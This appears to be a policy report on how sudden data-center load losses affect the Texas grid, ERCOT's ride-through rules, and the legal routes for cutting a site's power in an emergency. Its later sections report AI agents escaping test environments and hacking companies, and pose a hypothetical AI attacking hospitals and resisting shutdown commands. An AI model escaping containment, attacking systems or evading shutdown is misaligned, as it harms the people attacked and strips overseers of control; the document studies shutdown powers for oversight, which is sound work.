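The grid operator doesn't need to know which of these has happened, because each relieves the shortage equally. Finding out would require readings from the customer's own equipment inside the site, such as the power use of its chips and server racks.

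## What the sudden loss of a large site does to the grid

When a data center disconnects from the grid, power plants keep producing the electricity it was using. This helps during a shortage. At other times, or if far more demand disappears than planned, the surplus speeds up the generators and raises the voltage. Either effect can cause power plants and other customers to disconnect too.

### How fast frequency rises

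ERCOT's *Inertia* (2018) explains that the more energy the generators' spinning rotors hold, the more the grid resists a change in frequency. A standard formula gives the rate at which frequency starts to rise:

Rate (Hz per second) = lost power × nominal frequency ÷ (2 × stored rotational energy)

The 2 is there because a rotor's energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so a 1% gain in energy raises the speed by about 0.5%.

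*Status Update* (Kang, 2026) uses two study cases of the Texas grid, one with about 201 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy and one with 174 and about 22 fewer generators spinning. If the grid suddenly lost 2,600 MW of demand in the first case, frequency would initially rise at 0.39 Hz per second (2,600 × 60 ÷ (2 × 201,000)).

| Sudden loss of demand | Initial rise with 201 GW-seconds | Initial rise with 174 GW-seconds |
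|---|---|---|
| 260 MW | 0.04 Hz per second | 0.04 Hz per second |
| 1,000 MW | 0.15 Hz per second | 0.17 Hz per second |
| 2,600 MW | 0.39 Hz per second | 0.45 Hz per second |
| 3,200 MW | 0.48 Hz per second | 0.55 Hz per second |

According to Grid Monitor's *09/19/2025 ERCOT LLWG Meeting Summary*, ERCOT is studying how much load the grid can lose at once with frequency staying below 60.4 Hz. Rising at 0.48 Hz per second, frequency would reach that level in less than a second if nothing slowed it. Power plants and batteries slow the rise by automatically cutting their output, so the peak frequency depends on how much output they can still cut.

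Plants already running at their minimum can't reduce output when a large site suddenly disconnects. When ERCOT first studied the problem, it searched its records for the worst case and chose 2:47 a.m. on March 12, 2024 (ERCOT, *FAQ*, 2025). Even with fewer heavy rotors turning, a windy night may be safer than it looks because wind farms have plenty of output to cut.

How far frequency rises depends as much on the size of the grid as on the size of the loss. *ERCOT Perspective on Large Load Modeling Needs* (Conto, 2025) reports that faults near Odessa, in West Texas, led to a loss of about 1,600 MW of demand on December 7, 2022, and that frequency reached 60.235 Hz. Two generators producing 112 MW tripped, and frequency took 12.5 minutes to return to normal. A similar loss in Virginia in 2024 raised frequency by a fifth as much, because Virginia is part of the much larger grid that covers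 most of eastern North America.

Data centers and crypto mines were a small part of the Odessa loss. Conto attributes about 162 MW to ten large electronic loads and about 420 MW to oil and gas sites. The fault also lasted 20 cycles (a third of a second), while protection normally clears a fault in four to seven cycles. The event is good evidence of what a sudden loss does to the Texas grid, but little evidence of how often data centers will cause one.

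### Why voltage rises too

Heavy current pulls down the voltage along a transmission line, so utilities use capacitor banks to push it back up. If a large site suddenly disconnects, the current falls but the capacitors stay connected, and the voltage goes too high until someone switches them out. The effect is local, so a loss too small to change frequency much can still cause voltage problems near the site.

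A sudden loss can also overload lines. If a region with many power plants loses a big customer, the power that customer was using flows out to the rest of the grid. ESIG's *Engaging with Large Loads* reports that ERCOT has lowered the permitted flow on some groups of lines to leave room for this extra power, which means holding back power plants in those regions even when no such loss occurs.

### Virginia, July 2024

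At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230,000-volt line in Northern Virginia and caused a short circuit. Most faults on overhead lines are brief, so utilities set breakers to reclose automatically. This fault was permanent, so each attempt to reclose caused another dip in voltage. There were six dips in 82 seconds, according to NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

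Each fault cut the voltage nearby to between 25% and 40% of normal, and utility equipment cleared it correctly within 66 milliseconds. About 1,500 MW of demand disappeared from the grid, all of it because data centers' own equipment switched them to backup power.

Most of the sites stayed on the grid through the first two dips. Many had controls that counted disturbances and, typically after three within a minute, switched the site to backup power until someone switched it back by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW of load disconnected at that moment and stayed off the grid for hours.

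Other sites had a different kind of backup, in which a heavy flywheel supplies power while a diesel engine starts. These systems also disconnect from the grid at the first voltage dip, and someone usually has to reconnect them by hand, whereas ordinary battery systems reconnect within moments of the voltage recovering.

Frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage reached 107% of normal, and operators disconnected capacitor banks to lower it. None of this endangered the grid, but the operators had planned for the sudden loss of power plants and had not expected to lose so much demand at once.

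Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues in POWER's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that nobody had coordinated the utility's reclosing sequence with the data centers' counters. That seems right. Each was sensible alone, but the utility could have prevented most of the loss by changing its reclosing settings, and so could the data centers by changing their counters.

### Larger losses since then

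Dominion's zone in Virginia lost about another 1,500 MW of demand on February 17, 2025. According to Savalia, NERC counted two losses of more than 1,000 MW caused by data centers' own equipment that year, and many above 100 MW. NERC (2026) also reviewed crypto mines that cut their demand during ordinary faults. The board papers for NERC's May 2026 alert (*Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting*, 2026) cite numerous such losses since 2022 in the eastern and Texas grids, none of which planners' studies had predicted. In the alert, which is advisory, NERC asks planners to study at least once a year how much demand a single fault could remove.

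The largest loss in PJM's history came after the alert, on July 22, 2026. A mechanical failure took a 230,000-volt line out of service at 7:56 a.m. PJM reports that 2,970 MW of data centers moved to backup power in response to the fault. This raised the voltage so much that another 1,099 MW disconnected. Total load on PJM's grid fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW.

Operators lowered the output of power plants and used equipment that absorbs excess voltage. PJM brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes; NERC allows 30. The same loss on the smaller Texas grid would have been more than ERCOT thinks it can safely lose.

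### ERCOT's limit on sudden losses

ERCOT's current limit on the demand lost in a single event is 3,200 MW, the most the grid can lose without risking unstable frequency. The limit applies to the combined demand of all the sites that one fault might disconnect, wherever they are. ERCOT's studies in September 2025 used a limit of 2,600 MW (ERCOT, 2025).

*Final Ad Hoc Interim Voltage Ride-Through Assessment for Large Loads* (Cheng, 2026) reported in May 2026 that four groups of sites, two in West Texas and two in North and North Central Texas, could exceed the limit on sudden load loss. The study covered about 20,000 MW of large loads, including eight sites whose owners hoped to start them up before July. It simulated short circuits at 147 places on the transmission system. In the worst cases, between 5,438 MW and 5,957 MW of load disconnected, nearly twice the limit.

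ERCOT's voltage tests were computer simulations, so no site actually disconnected. CNA's *Texas grid flags risks as data centers, crypto sites fail voltage tests* wrongly reported that these groups had "abruptly disconnected from the Texas grid during a test". The simulations assumed that every site was drawing all the power ERCOT had approved for it. ERCOT's *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026) says that each group was still drawing less than 3,200 MW in June.

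Actual losses of data center and crypto mine load in Texas have been much smaller than the simulated ones. CNA counts at least 26 events since 2023, and as of mid-2025 the largest had removed 432 MW of load. ERCOT says this is because no severe short circuit had recently hit a high-voltage line near many of these sites. That was luck, so the smaller losses are not a reason to dismiss the simulations.

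ERCOT may limit a group's draw if it is likely to exceed 3,200 MW. The largest group has approval for 6,684 MW, so its members might have to share less than half of that, even when plenty of power is available. EirGrid already limits Irish data centers for the same reason. New Texas sites must also pass a quarterly stability study before they start up, and ERCOT can make its approval conditional on such a limit.

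ERCOT has a separate rule for sites that lose power because the faulted line was their only supply. Large loads that submitted their connection studies on or after June 1, 2025, can't use a layout in which one such failure would cut off more than 1,000 MW. These sites can also count toward the 3,200 MW limit. Under Cheng's preliminary method, if a fault would directly cut off a 900 MW site, the sensitive sites nearby could draw only 2,300 MW in total.

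In *PGRR 122 Reliability Performance Criteria for Loss of Load*, Huang (2026) proposed making the 3,200 MW limit a formal planning rule. Planners would first look for a transmission upgrade costing less than $200 million. If none worked, they could approve less load in the area, or ERCOT could curtail sites in real time. The proposal was still before ERCOT's committees in June.

### What Texas sites must now withstand

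The Public Utility Commission of Texas voted 5 to 0 on July 9, 2026, to approve ride-through requirements for large data centers and crypto mines. The requirements took effect on August 1. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) gives the voltages a site must ride through and for how long, with voltage measured where the site connects to the grid.

| Voltage, as a share of normal | How long the site must stay connected |
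|---|---|
| Above 120% | No requirement |
| 110% to 120% | 1 second |
| 90% to 110% | Indefinitely |
| 80% to 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50% to 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| 35% to 50% | 0.25 seconds |
| Below 35% | 0.15 seconds |

A site must also stay connected indefinitely at any frequency from 58.8 Hz to 61.2 Hz, and for 299 seconds outside that range, down to 57.5 Hz or up to 63 Hz. A site is exempt if it is on one of the relays that cut load when frequency falls, or if ERCOT pays it to disconnect in those conditions.

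When the voltage falls below 80%, a site may stay connected but briefly draw less power. It must return to at least 90% of its earlier level within two seconds of the voltage recovering. Sites that meet their connection requirements after January 1, 2028, face stricter rules. If they can't keep drawing power while the voltage is between 50% and 80%, they may switch to batteries, but must return to grid power within half a second.

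The requirements also ban the counters that caused most of the Virginia loss. If a site's equipment needs one, the site must stay connected through at least six dips in 90 seconds. The Virginia fault caused six dips in 82 seconds, each shorter than the times in the table, so a site that met the Texas requirements would have stayed connected.

The Texas rules do less about high voltage. Until 2028, a site may disconnect from the grid if the voltage stays above 108% of normal for five seconds and the site's equipment needs protecting. High voltage drove the second wave of disconnections in Virginia in July 2026. Until the Texas rule changes, a similar sequence could happen there without anyone breaking the rules if operators were slow to bring the voltage down.

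### Who is exempt

A site is exempt if it was drawing power, or had ERCOT's written approval to start, by November 14, 2025. Some unfinished projects are also exempt, but only if they had signed and funded their connection agreements by that date. Most also needed an approved connection study. A project that didn't have to go through ERCOT's study process can qualify without an approved study if it starts drawing power by December 31, 2026. Some of those projects may lose their exemption because of ERCOT's pause on start-ups.

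An exempt site loses that status if it makes a change big enough to require a new connection study. Otherwise it can keep its old equipment indefinitely, and Huang acknowledges that the requirements leave out most existing sites and most due to open soon. The requirements will slow the growth of the risk, but the sites in Cheng's four groups don't meet the new standard and many will never have to. ERCOT's *New Ride-through Requirements for Large Computational Facilities* (2026) says that exempt sites may sometimes have to curtail instead of meeting the standard.

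### Disconnecting a site that fails

If a site that isn't exempt disconnects from the grid when it should have stayed connected, its owner has 90 days from ERCOT's request to find the cause, 90 more to submit a plan and another 180 to carry it out. The site can normally keep operating throughout those 360 days.

ERCOT can act much sooner if the site's operation poses "an imminent risk to local or system reliability". It can then require the site to disconnect and stay off until the owner shows, to ERCOT's satisfaction, that the site can meet the requirements. The rule sets no minimum notice or maximum duration, and it applies even when the state isn't short of electricity. But ERCOT can order this only after a site has breached its ride-through requirements, which exempt sites don't have.

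Industry groups objected to the cost. Jessi Goostree, executive director of the Texas Blockchain Council, said members would pay $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt (Webb, 2026, *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*). That would be $130 million to $260 million for a 260 MW site. Goostree thought ERCOT should first have studied whether new transmission lines, power plants and market services could solve the problem.

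ERCOT had studied some of these alternatives. Huang reports that transmission upgrades would not prevent the loss in most of the cases tested, and that a new reserve service to bring frequency down quickly would not be effective either. This is a fairly strong reply, but it doesn't show that the requirements are worth their cost, which is uncertain. Savalia, who works for a company that would have to pay for compliance, says some sites need only new settings or firmware, others need a redesign that takes years, and some existing sites can't comply at all.

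The Data Center Coalition's *NOGRR Comments* (2026) asked for a slower process with more engineering work. The coalition also wanted a later cutoff date, which would have exempted more sites, but the commission kept November 14, 2025.

The Blockchain Council and Texas Industrial Energy Consumers, which represents large industrial customers, argued that ERCOT has no authority over retail customers. ERCOT's *NOGRR Comments* (2026) rejected that argument, along with a claim that the requirements are unlawfully retroactive. R. Floyd Walker, of the commission's staff, compared the requirements to rules for home wiring, which affect homeowners without regulating them. The analogy doesn't quite answer the objection, because the industry groups were disputing whether ERCOT is the right body to write such a rule, and this rule places duties directly on the "Customer". The commission's approval helps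 ERCOT's case more than the analogy does, but a court could still have to decide.

The rest of the country is behind Texas in setting ride-through requirements for data centers. PJM sent FERC its own ride-through proposal on November 16 (PJM, 2026). NERC's first standards for data centers won't set minimum ride-through times, which PJM expects in 2027.

### Taking sites off in stages

A planned cut differs from an accident mainly because the operator chooses when it happens and can turn down power plants to match. In February 2021, Texas utilities cut 20,000 MW of demand, more than six times the current limit on sudden losses. This did not push the grid's frequency too high, because so many power plants had already failed.

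The Texas grid can easily absorb the disconnection of one 260 MW site. If the frequency change were proportional to that in the Odessa event, frequency would rise by about 0.04 Hz. The utility would still need to watch the local voltage, and might need to switch out a capacitor bank before disconnecting the site.

Dropping many sites at once is riskier. Disconnecting twelve 260 MW sites together would remove 3,120 MW of load, just within ERCOT's limit, and the resulting high voltage might cause other data centers to disconnect as well. Losing all of the roughly 3,400 MW of data centers in Texas would by itself exceed the limit.

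A cautious operator would leave room for a fault happening at the same time. In 2025, ERCOT's simulations showed that one fault in West Texas could remove up to 2,500 MW. Subtracting that from 3,200 MW leaves 700 MW, enough to disconnect two 260 MW sites at a time. The operator would then wait for frequency and voltage to settle before disconnecting the next pair. If each wait took as long as the recovery from the Odessa event, disconnecting all 12 sites would take about an hour.

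Asking the sites to ramp down is gentler and takes only a little longer. At 20 MW a minute, the Southwest Power Pool's normal maximum, two sites together reach zero in 13 minutes, and all six pairs reach zero in 78 minutes. The utility can open each site's breaker with little disturbance to the grid once the site is drawing almost no power.

Disconnecting sites in different areas limits the rise in voltage in any one place. It is better to disconnect a campus of more than 1,000 MW one transformer at a time, if its wiring allows. If there is no shortage, an afternoon of high demand is a better time to disconnect sites than a mild spring night, when power plants may have little room to reduce their output.

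These precautions take time. If a line is about to overload, the operator may have to open a breaker immediately and deal with the voltage afterwards.

### Bringing sites back

After a brief fault, a data center should return to grid power within seconds, because power plants are still producing the electricity it was using. In Kang's simulations, grid frequency generally behaved better with a return within two seconds than within one.

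Reconnecting a large site quickly after a long outage is dangerous. Power plants have reduced their output by then, so the sudden return of demand has the same effect as losing a power plant. If the 1,260 MW of demand that left the grid in Virginia in 2024 had all returned at once, frequency and voltage would have dropped. The return caused no significant trouble that day, but NERC advises utilities to write maximum ramp rates for reconnection into their agreements with large sites.

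The utility can close the breaker while the site's computers are still on backup power, so the site draws very little at first. Staff then move the load back in steps, and the grid operator raises generation to match. If 12 sites of 260 MW return one after another at 20 MW a minute, the process takes a little over two and a half hours. If all 12 returned together, each at that rate, power plants would have to add 240 MW every minute.

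Automatic controls can disrupt a schedule for reconnecting a site's load. If the site's batteries are set to return load to the grid as soon as they detect normal voltage, the full load may come back the moment the breaker closes. The May 2026 alert calls for planners to collect the voltage and delay at which each site reconnects. Control room operators also need those settings, and the site's staff may have to switch off automatic return before the utility closes the breaker.

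## Ordering a cut for reasons other than a power shortage

The powers that grid operators and utilities have over data centers are meant to keep electricity flowing. No federal or Texas law expressly lets anyone disconnect a site because of what its computers are doing. If an AI system escaped its owner's control while the grid had power to spare, or if someone used a data center to attack hospitals, officials would have to rely on a law written for another purpose to disconnect the site.

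AI systems have already escaped control on a smaller scale. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported in July that a pre-release OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked a technology startup. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* reports that Anthropic and Meta have also admitted that their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped tests and got into other companies' systems.

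The table lists the legal routes for a site in Texas. The times are rough estimates for officials who already have their evidence.

| Route | Who decides | What they must show | Time | Use on computing sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability instruction | ERCOT | A threat to the grid | Minutes | None known over what computers were doing |
| Utility's terms of service | Utility or retail supplier | A hazard, a breach or an unpaid bill | Minutes for a hazard, days or weeks otherwise | Bitcoin mines, for electrical reasons |
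| Cease-and-desist order | State utility commission | Immediate danger to the public, among other grounds | Hours | None known |
| Section 215A | President, then Secretary of Energy | An attack on the grid, or imminent danger of one | Hours to days | None known |
| State disaster powers | Governor | Severe harm, or an imminent threat of it | Hours | None known for a disconnection |
| Defense Production Act | President | A national defense need | Days | Reports from AI developers, but no cuts |
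| Communications Act, section 706 | President | War or the threat of war | Days | None known |
| Court order or warrant | Judge | Irreparable harm, or probable cause of a crime | Hours | Seizures of servers |

### What grid operators and utilities could do

NERC's standards require ERCOT to protect the reliability of its grid. ERCOT could therefore instruct a utility to open a data center's breaker if the site's software made its power draw swing fast enough to disturb the grid's frequency, or if someone at the site was attacking a utility's control system. It would not have these grounds if the site's computers were hacking into banks' systems while the site drew a steady 260 MW, because that would not threaten the grid.

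A utility may refuse an ERCOT instruction that would break the law, but it might carry one out anyway, because the operator at the switch usually can't tell why ERCOT wants a breaker opened. An instruction from ERCOT's control room is therefore both the fastest way to disconnect a site and the easiest to misuse, since an official who pressured the control room could get a site disconnected long before any court considered the matter.

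The utility can also cut off a customer on its own grounds. The standard Texas delivery tariff lets it suspend service at once if it knows that supplying the site is hazardous. A court would probably limit "hazardous" to electrical dangers, because the tariff's other grounds concern things like meter tampering and equipment that interferes with other customers' supply. A lawyer could still argue that powering a dangerous AI system is hazardous in the ordinary sense of the word. The utility also may not suspend service if doing so would create another life-threatening condition, as it could if the site hosted an ambulance dispatch system.

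In most of Texas, a retail supplier bills the customer and can ask the utility to disconnect a customer who doesn't pay. Disconnection normally requires at least 10 days' notice, although large customers can negotiate other terms. The supplier can't use this process against an owner who pays on time.

Breach of contract is more promising, because the parties can write the terms they want. The Texas commission could add a clause to its proposed standard contract for large loads, requiring the utility to disconnect a site when a court or a named official orders it. That would work better than a ban on dangerous computing, which would require the utility to judge software it can't see.

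Utilities have used their terms of service against computing sites, but over electrical problems rather than the software the sites ran. In 2018, for example, the public utility in Chelan County, Washington, tightened its rules for cutting off bitcoin miners who ran heavy loads without permission.

The Public Utility Commission of Texas can also issue cease-and-desist orders, without a hearing if necessary, against conduct that creates an immediate danger to public safety. This power covers people and companies regulated under the state's electricity law. A utility clearly qualifies, but the commission would have to find that the utility itself was creating the danger by supplying power to a paying customer. Senate Bill 6 arguably brought large data centers under the same law, which would let the commission issue an order directly to a data center's owner. No court seems to have decided whether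 it did.

### Section 215A and attacks on the grid

Congress added section 215A to the Federal Power Act in 2015 to deal with attacks on the grid. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a "grid security emergency" begins once the President gives the Secretary of Energy a written directive or determination identifying it. The Secretary may then order, without notice or a hearing, any emergency measures necessary to protect or restore the reliability of critical electric infrastructure. An order lasts up to 15 days, and the President can renew the emergency.

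The definition in the U.S. Code's *Critical electric infrastructure security* covers physical attacks, solar storms, electromagnetic pulses and "a malicious act using electronic communication". Each must significantly harm the reliability of critical electric infrastructure, or pose an imminent danger of doing so. An attack launched from a data center would therefore qualify if it hit power plants, but not if it did equal damage to hospitals.

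The section is less clear about an AI system that attacks the grid without anyone telling it to. It requires a malicious act but doesn't specify whose malice counts. The government could argue that breaking into a power plant's controls is malicious whoever or whatever does it. The owner could reply that a software accident is not an attack. I expect a court would side with the government during an emergency, since the section exists to protect the grid and the harm is the same whether or not a person ordered the attack.

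An order under section 215A can go to any "owner, user, or operator" of critical electric infrastructure. That plainly includes the utility and probably a data center on the transmission system, so the section covers customers more clearly than section 202(c) does. FERC has little authority over most Texas utilities, but U.S. Congress' *Federal Power Act* (1920) lists section 215A among the provisions that apply even to companies the Act otherwise doesn't cover. The Department of Energy (2018) wrote procedures for these orders, but no President appears to have declared such an emergency.

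### State and presidential powers

The Texas Disaster Act defines a disaster as severe or widespread harm, or an imminent threat of it, from any natural or man-made cause. Its list of examples has included a "cybersecurity event" since 2019. Once the governor declares a disaster, executive orders have the force of law, and the governor may commandeer private property to cope with it, if the state pays compensation. A declaration lasts 30 days unless the governor renews it.

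Governors have used disaster powers to respond to cyberattacks, though not to cut off anyone's electricity. Louisiana's governor declared an emergency in July 2019 after ransomware hit several school systems, which let him send technical help. A governor may not need a formal order to get a grid operator to act. ERCOT paused the start-up of large data centers the same day Governor Abbott asked for an audit.

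Some states have made it harder to defend an order to cut a data center's power for reasons other than a shortage. Montana's Right to Compute Act, passed in 2025, requires any government restriction on the lawful use of computing resources to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. An order would meet that test if it were meant to stop an attack on hospitals, but not if it rested on a vague fear of AI.

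The President's powers over industry fit less well. The Defense Production Act allows the President to allocate materials, services and facilities to promote the national defense. In January 2001, the federal government used it to keep gas flowing to a nearly bankrupt California utility. In 2023, President Biden used it to make AI developers report on their largest training runs and computing clusters. Neither use resembled an order to switch a site off, and allocating a site's electricity to other users would make little sense without a power shortage.

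Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the President close facilities for wire communication, but only after proclaiming war or the threat of war. The section might allow an order to cut a data center's fiber-optic links. In a cyberattack, cutting these links could be better than cutting the power, because it stops the attack and preserves the evidence on running machines.

A President who ordered a cut without a statute authorizing it would probably lose in court. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorized it.

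In 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted an AI company by a different route, export controls. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons technology committee, told fellow MPs that the US had withdrawn foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). LawAI, a legal research group, took no position on whether the decision was wise, but criticized officials for improvising with powers not designed for AI and giving the company no due process. Disconnecting a data center under a disaster or defense law would invite the same criticism.

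### Going to a judge

A Texas judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing from the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable injury. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it. The state attorney general or a hospital under attack could apply for one. The application should name the utility as well as the data center's owner, because an order against the owner alone might not bind the utility, which controls the breaker. The utility could comply without breaching the standard delivery tariff, which lets it suspend service when a court authorizes it.

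Federal agents have another option if the owner is knowingly letting the site's computers be used to commit a crime. A magistrate judge can issue a warrant, by telephone if necessary, to seize property used in the crime. Courts can also order outside companies to help. In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring a telephone company to help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialed. Requiring a utility to open a breaker would be similar, but it could do the utility's customer far more damage.

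Courts have the best record of acting against computing sites. In March 2011, Microsoft and US marshals used a federal court order to seize servers from hosting companies in seven cities, which shut down Rustock, a network of hijacked computers.

Shutting down a data center can harm bystanders. In April 2009, FBI agents seized the equipment of Core IP Networks, a data center company in Dallas. Its chief executive said that about 50 businesses lost service and that the seizure affected access to 911. A judge had approved the search, so judicial approval does not always prevent this kind of harm.

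### A 260 MW site whose owner refuses

Suppose an AI system at a 260 MW data center near Houston is breaking into hospitals' computers across Texas and has forced several emergency rooms to close. The grid is operating normally. The data center's owner has paid its bills, knows about the attack and refuses to shut anything down.

CenterPoint's control room could open the breakers in seconds, but there is no electrical hazard or breach of contract to justify doing so. ERCOT has no grounds to order a cut either, because the grid is not under threat. Section 215A doesn't apply, because nobody is attacking electric infrastructure. The state utility commission could try a cease-and-desist order, but it is uncertain whether Senate Bill 6 gave it authority over the owner.

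The governor is therefore probably the first person who could lawfully order the breakers opened. He could declare a disaster because closed emergency rooms are severe harm from a man-made cause and the attack is a cybersecurity event. He could then commandeer the site's substation and direct CenterPoint to open the breakers, perhaps all within an hour or two of seeing the evidence. Mayors and county judges can use some of the same powers, but only locally, and this attack extends across the state.

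The owner's best argument would be that commandeering means taking property to use it, while the governor only wants to stop someone else from using it. A court might agree, so the answer can be no stronger than "probably". A restraining order would be safer for everyone, and a judge available at night might issue one almost as quickly.

If the AI system had only copied itself to another server without permission, the governor would struggle to show severe or imminent harm, and a judge would be the first person able to act. If it were attacking CenterPoint's control system instead of hospitals, an ERCOT shift supervisor could order the site off within minutes.

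Backup power could keep the attack going after the breakers opened, so the order should also cover the generators, batteries and any fuel deliveries. Someone would have to enter the site to enforce it.

### Proposals for a shutdown power

In June 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors, including Conservatives and a Plaid Cymru member, proposed a new clause for the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (UK Parliament, 2026), would allow regulations that let a minister order the shutdown of a data center or of an AI system it runs. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had caused or contributed to a compromise of important computer systems, and that this posed a catastrophic risk.

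Data centers would have to install any equipment needed to obey, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular drills. If an operator broke these rules, the minister could close the premises or turn systems off. The operator could then ask the High Court to cancel these measures or award compensation. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of ordering a shutdown.

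Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, but the government rejected the idea in September. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available or was developed elsewhere, according to a BBC report reposted on Slashdot as *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This is a good argument against trying to keep a model out of the country, but it is much weaker when the computers causing the damage are in Britain.

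The bill already contains a broader power that lets ministers give directions to regulated companies, including large data centers, when national security is at risk. In the Lords debate that Westminster Brief published, a minister called these powers "last-resort levers" and gave the example of making an organization remove an intruder from its network. In a committee debate recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43*, an MP noted that ministers could withhold their reasons on national security grounds and that the directions would override conflicting legal requirements. An order to switch off an AI system might fit within this power, although the ministers' examples were milder.

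In October, the British government proposed an amendment aimed at companies that make AI models. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that it would let the government inspect developers anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and penalize those that refused. Smith objected that Parliament had almost no time to examine the amendment and that it could delay British access to the best models.

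The main American proposal also targets companies. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after a serious incident. Such incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage, interference with a shutdown instruction, and pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend.

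The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could appeal to a federal court, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. The Secretary could fine the company up to $20 million a day for disobeying, but only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The bill gives no instructions to utilities, and if the owner of the Houston site still refused, the government would have to go to court, as it can now.

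Both the American bill and Sobel's clause might fail to cover an unreleased model that escapes during testing, as OpenAI's did in July, even though that kind of system prompted the American bill. The bill covers companies that make the AI system available to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, although the Secretary could change these definitions. Sobel's clause covers systems available to many people in Britain or to essential services.

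Other American proposals would act before an emergency. The FRONTIER Act, also introduced in July according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, would set up outside checks on the most powerful models. If a checker found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in favor. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for mandatory testing in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further, calling for government power to block risky training. Such a block would be an order to a company, and the power would need to be cut only if the company disobeyed.

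California came closest to putting a shutdown duty on data centers themselves. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run a very powerful model. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

### Cutting the power or ordering the company

The case for a power cut is strongest when the company's own controls have failed. An AI system that has interfered with one shutdown command may interfere with the next, but a substation breaker doesn't depend on the software inside the building. Cutting the power also works against an owner who would rather pay fines than stop. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu pointed out that no law guarantees that AI companies can shut down their most powerful systems.

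In most other cases, ordering the company to act is better than cutting its power. Its engineers can stop one AI system while keeping a hospital's records online in the same building. They can also preserve evidence and shut down copies in other states or countries, which no Texas utility can reach. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, argues that organizations should be able to revoke a single agent's access without touching anything else. That is sensible preparation, but it depends on someone still controlling the system that grants access.

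If copies of an AI system have already spread widely, disconnecting one site achieves little. Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research institute, examined in 2025 how governments could respond to such a system once it had spread around the world. The options included shutting down the internet and setting off nuclear explosions at high altitude to disable electronics and power grids. Because these measures are so destructive, disconnecting a single site early looks more valuable, provided officials can find the right site.

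Finding the source of an attack may be difficult because attackers often route their traffic through other people's computers, so the site that seems to be attacking may itself be a victim. A false report could also be an easy way to take a competitor offline. Any official with the power to cut off a data center could use that power against a newspaper's website or an opponent's campaign. Sobel's clause and the American bill both rely mainly on checks after the cutoff, when much of the damage would already be done.

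An intruder who got into the remote shutdown equipment in Sobel's plan could turn off data centers across Britain. Existing breakers have the same weakness, but utilities already have to protect the systems that control them.

A legislature could combine the two approaches. An official would order the company to act within a short deadline, and if the company failed to, a judge could direct the utility to cut the site's power. Going to a judge would add a few hours at most, and the judge could ask who else depends on the site before anyone lost power. If an attack were closing emergency rooms, the law could let the official order the cut immediately and require a judge's approval within a day.
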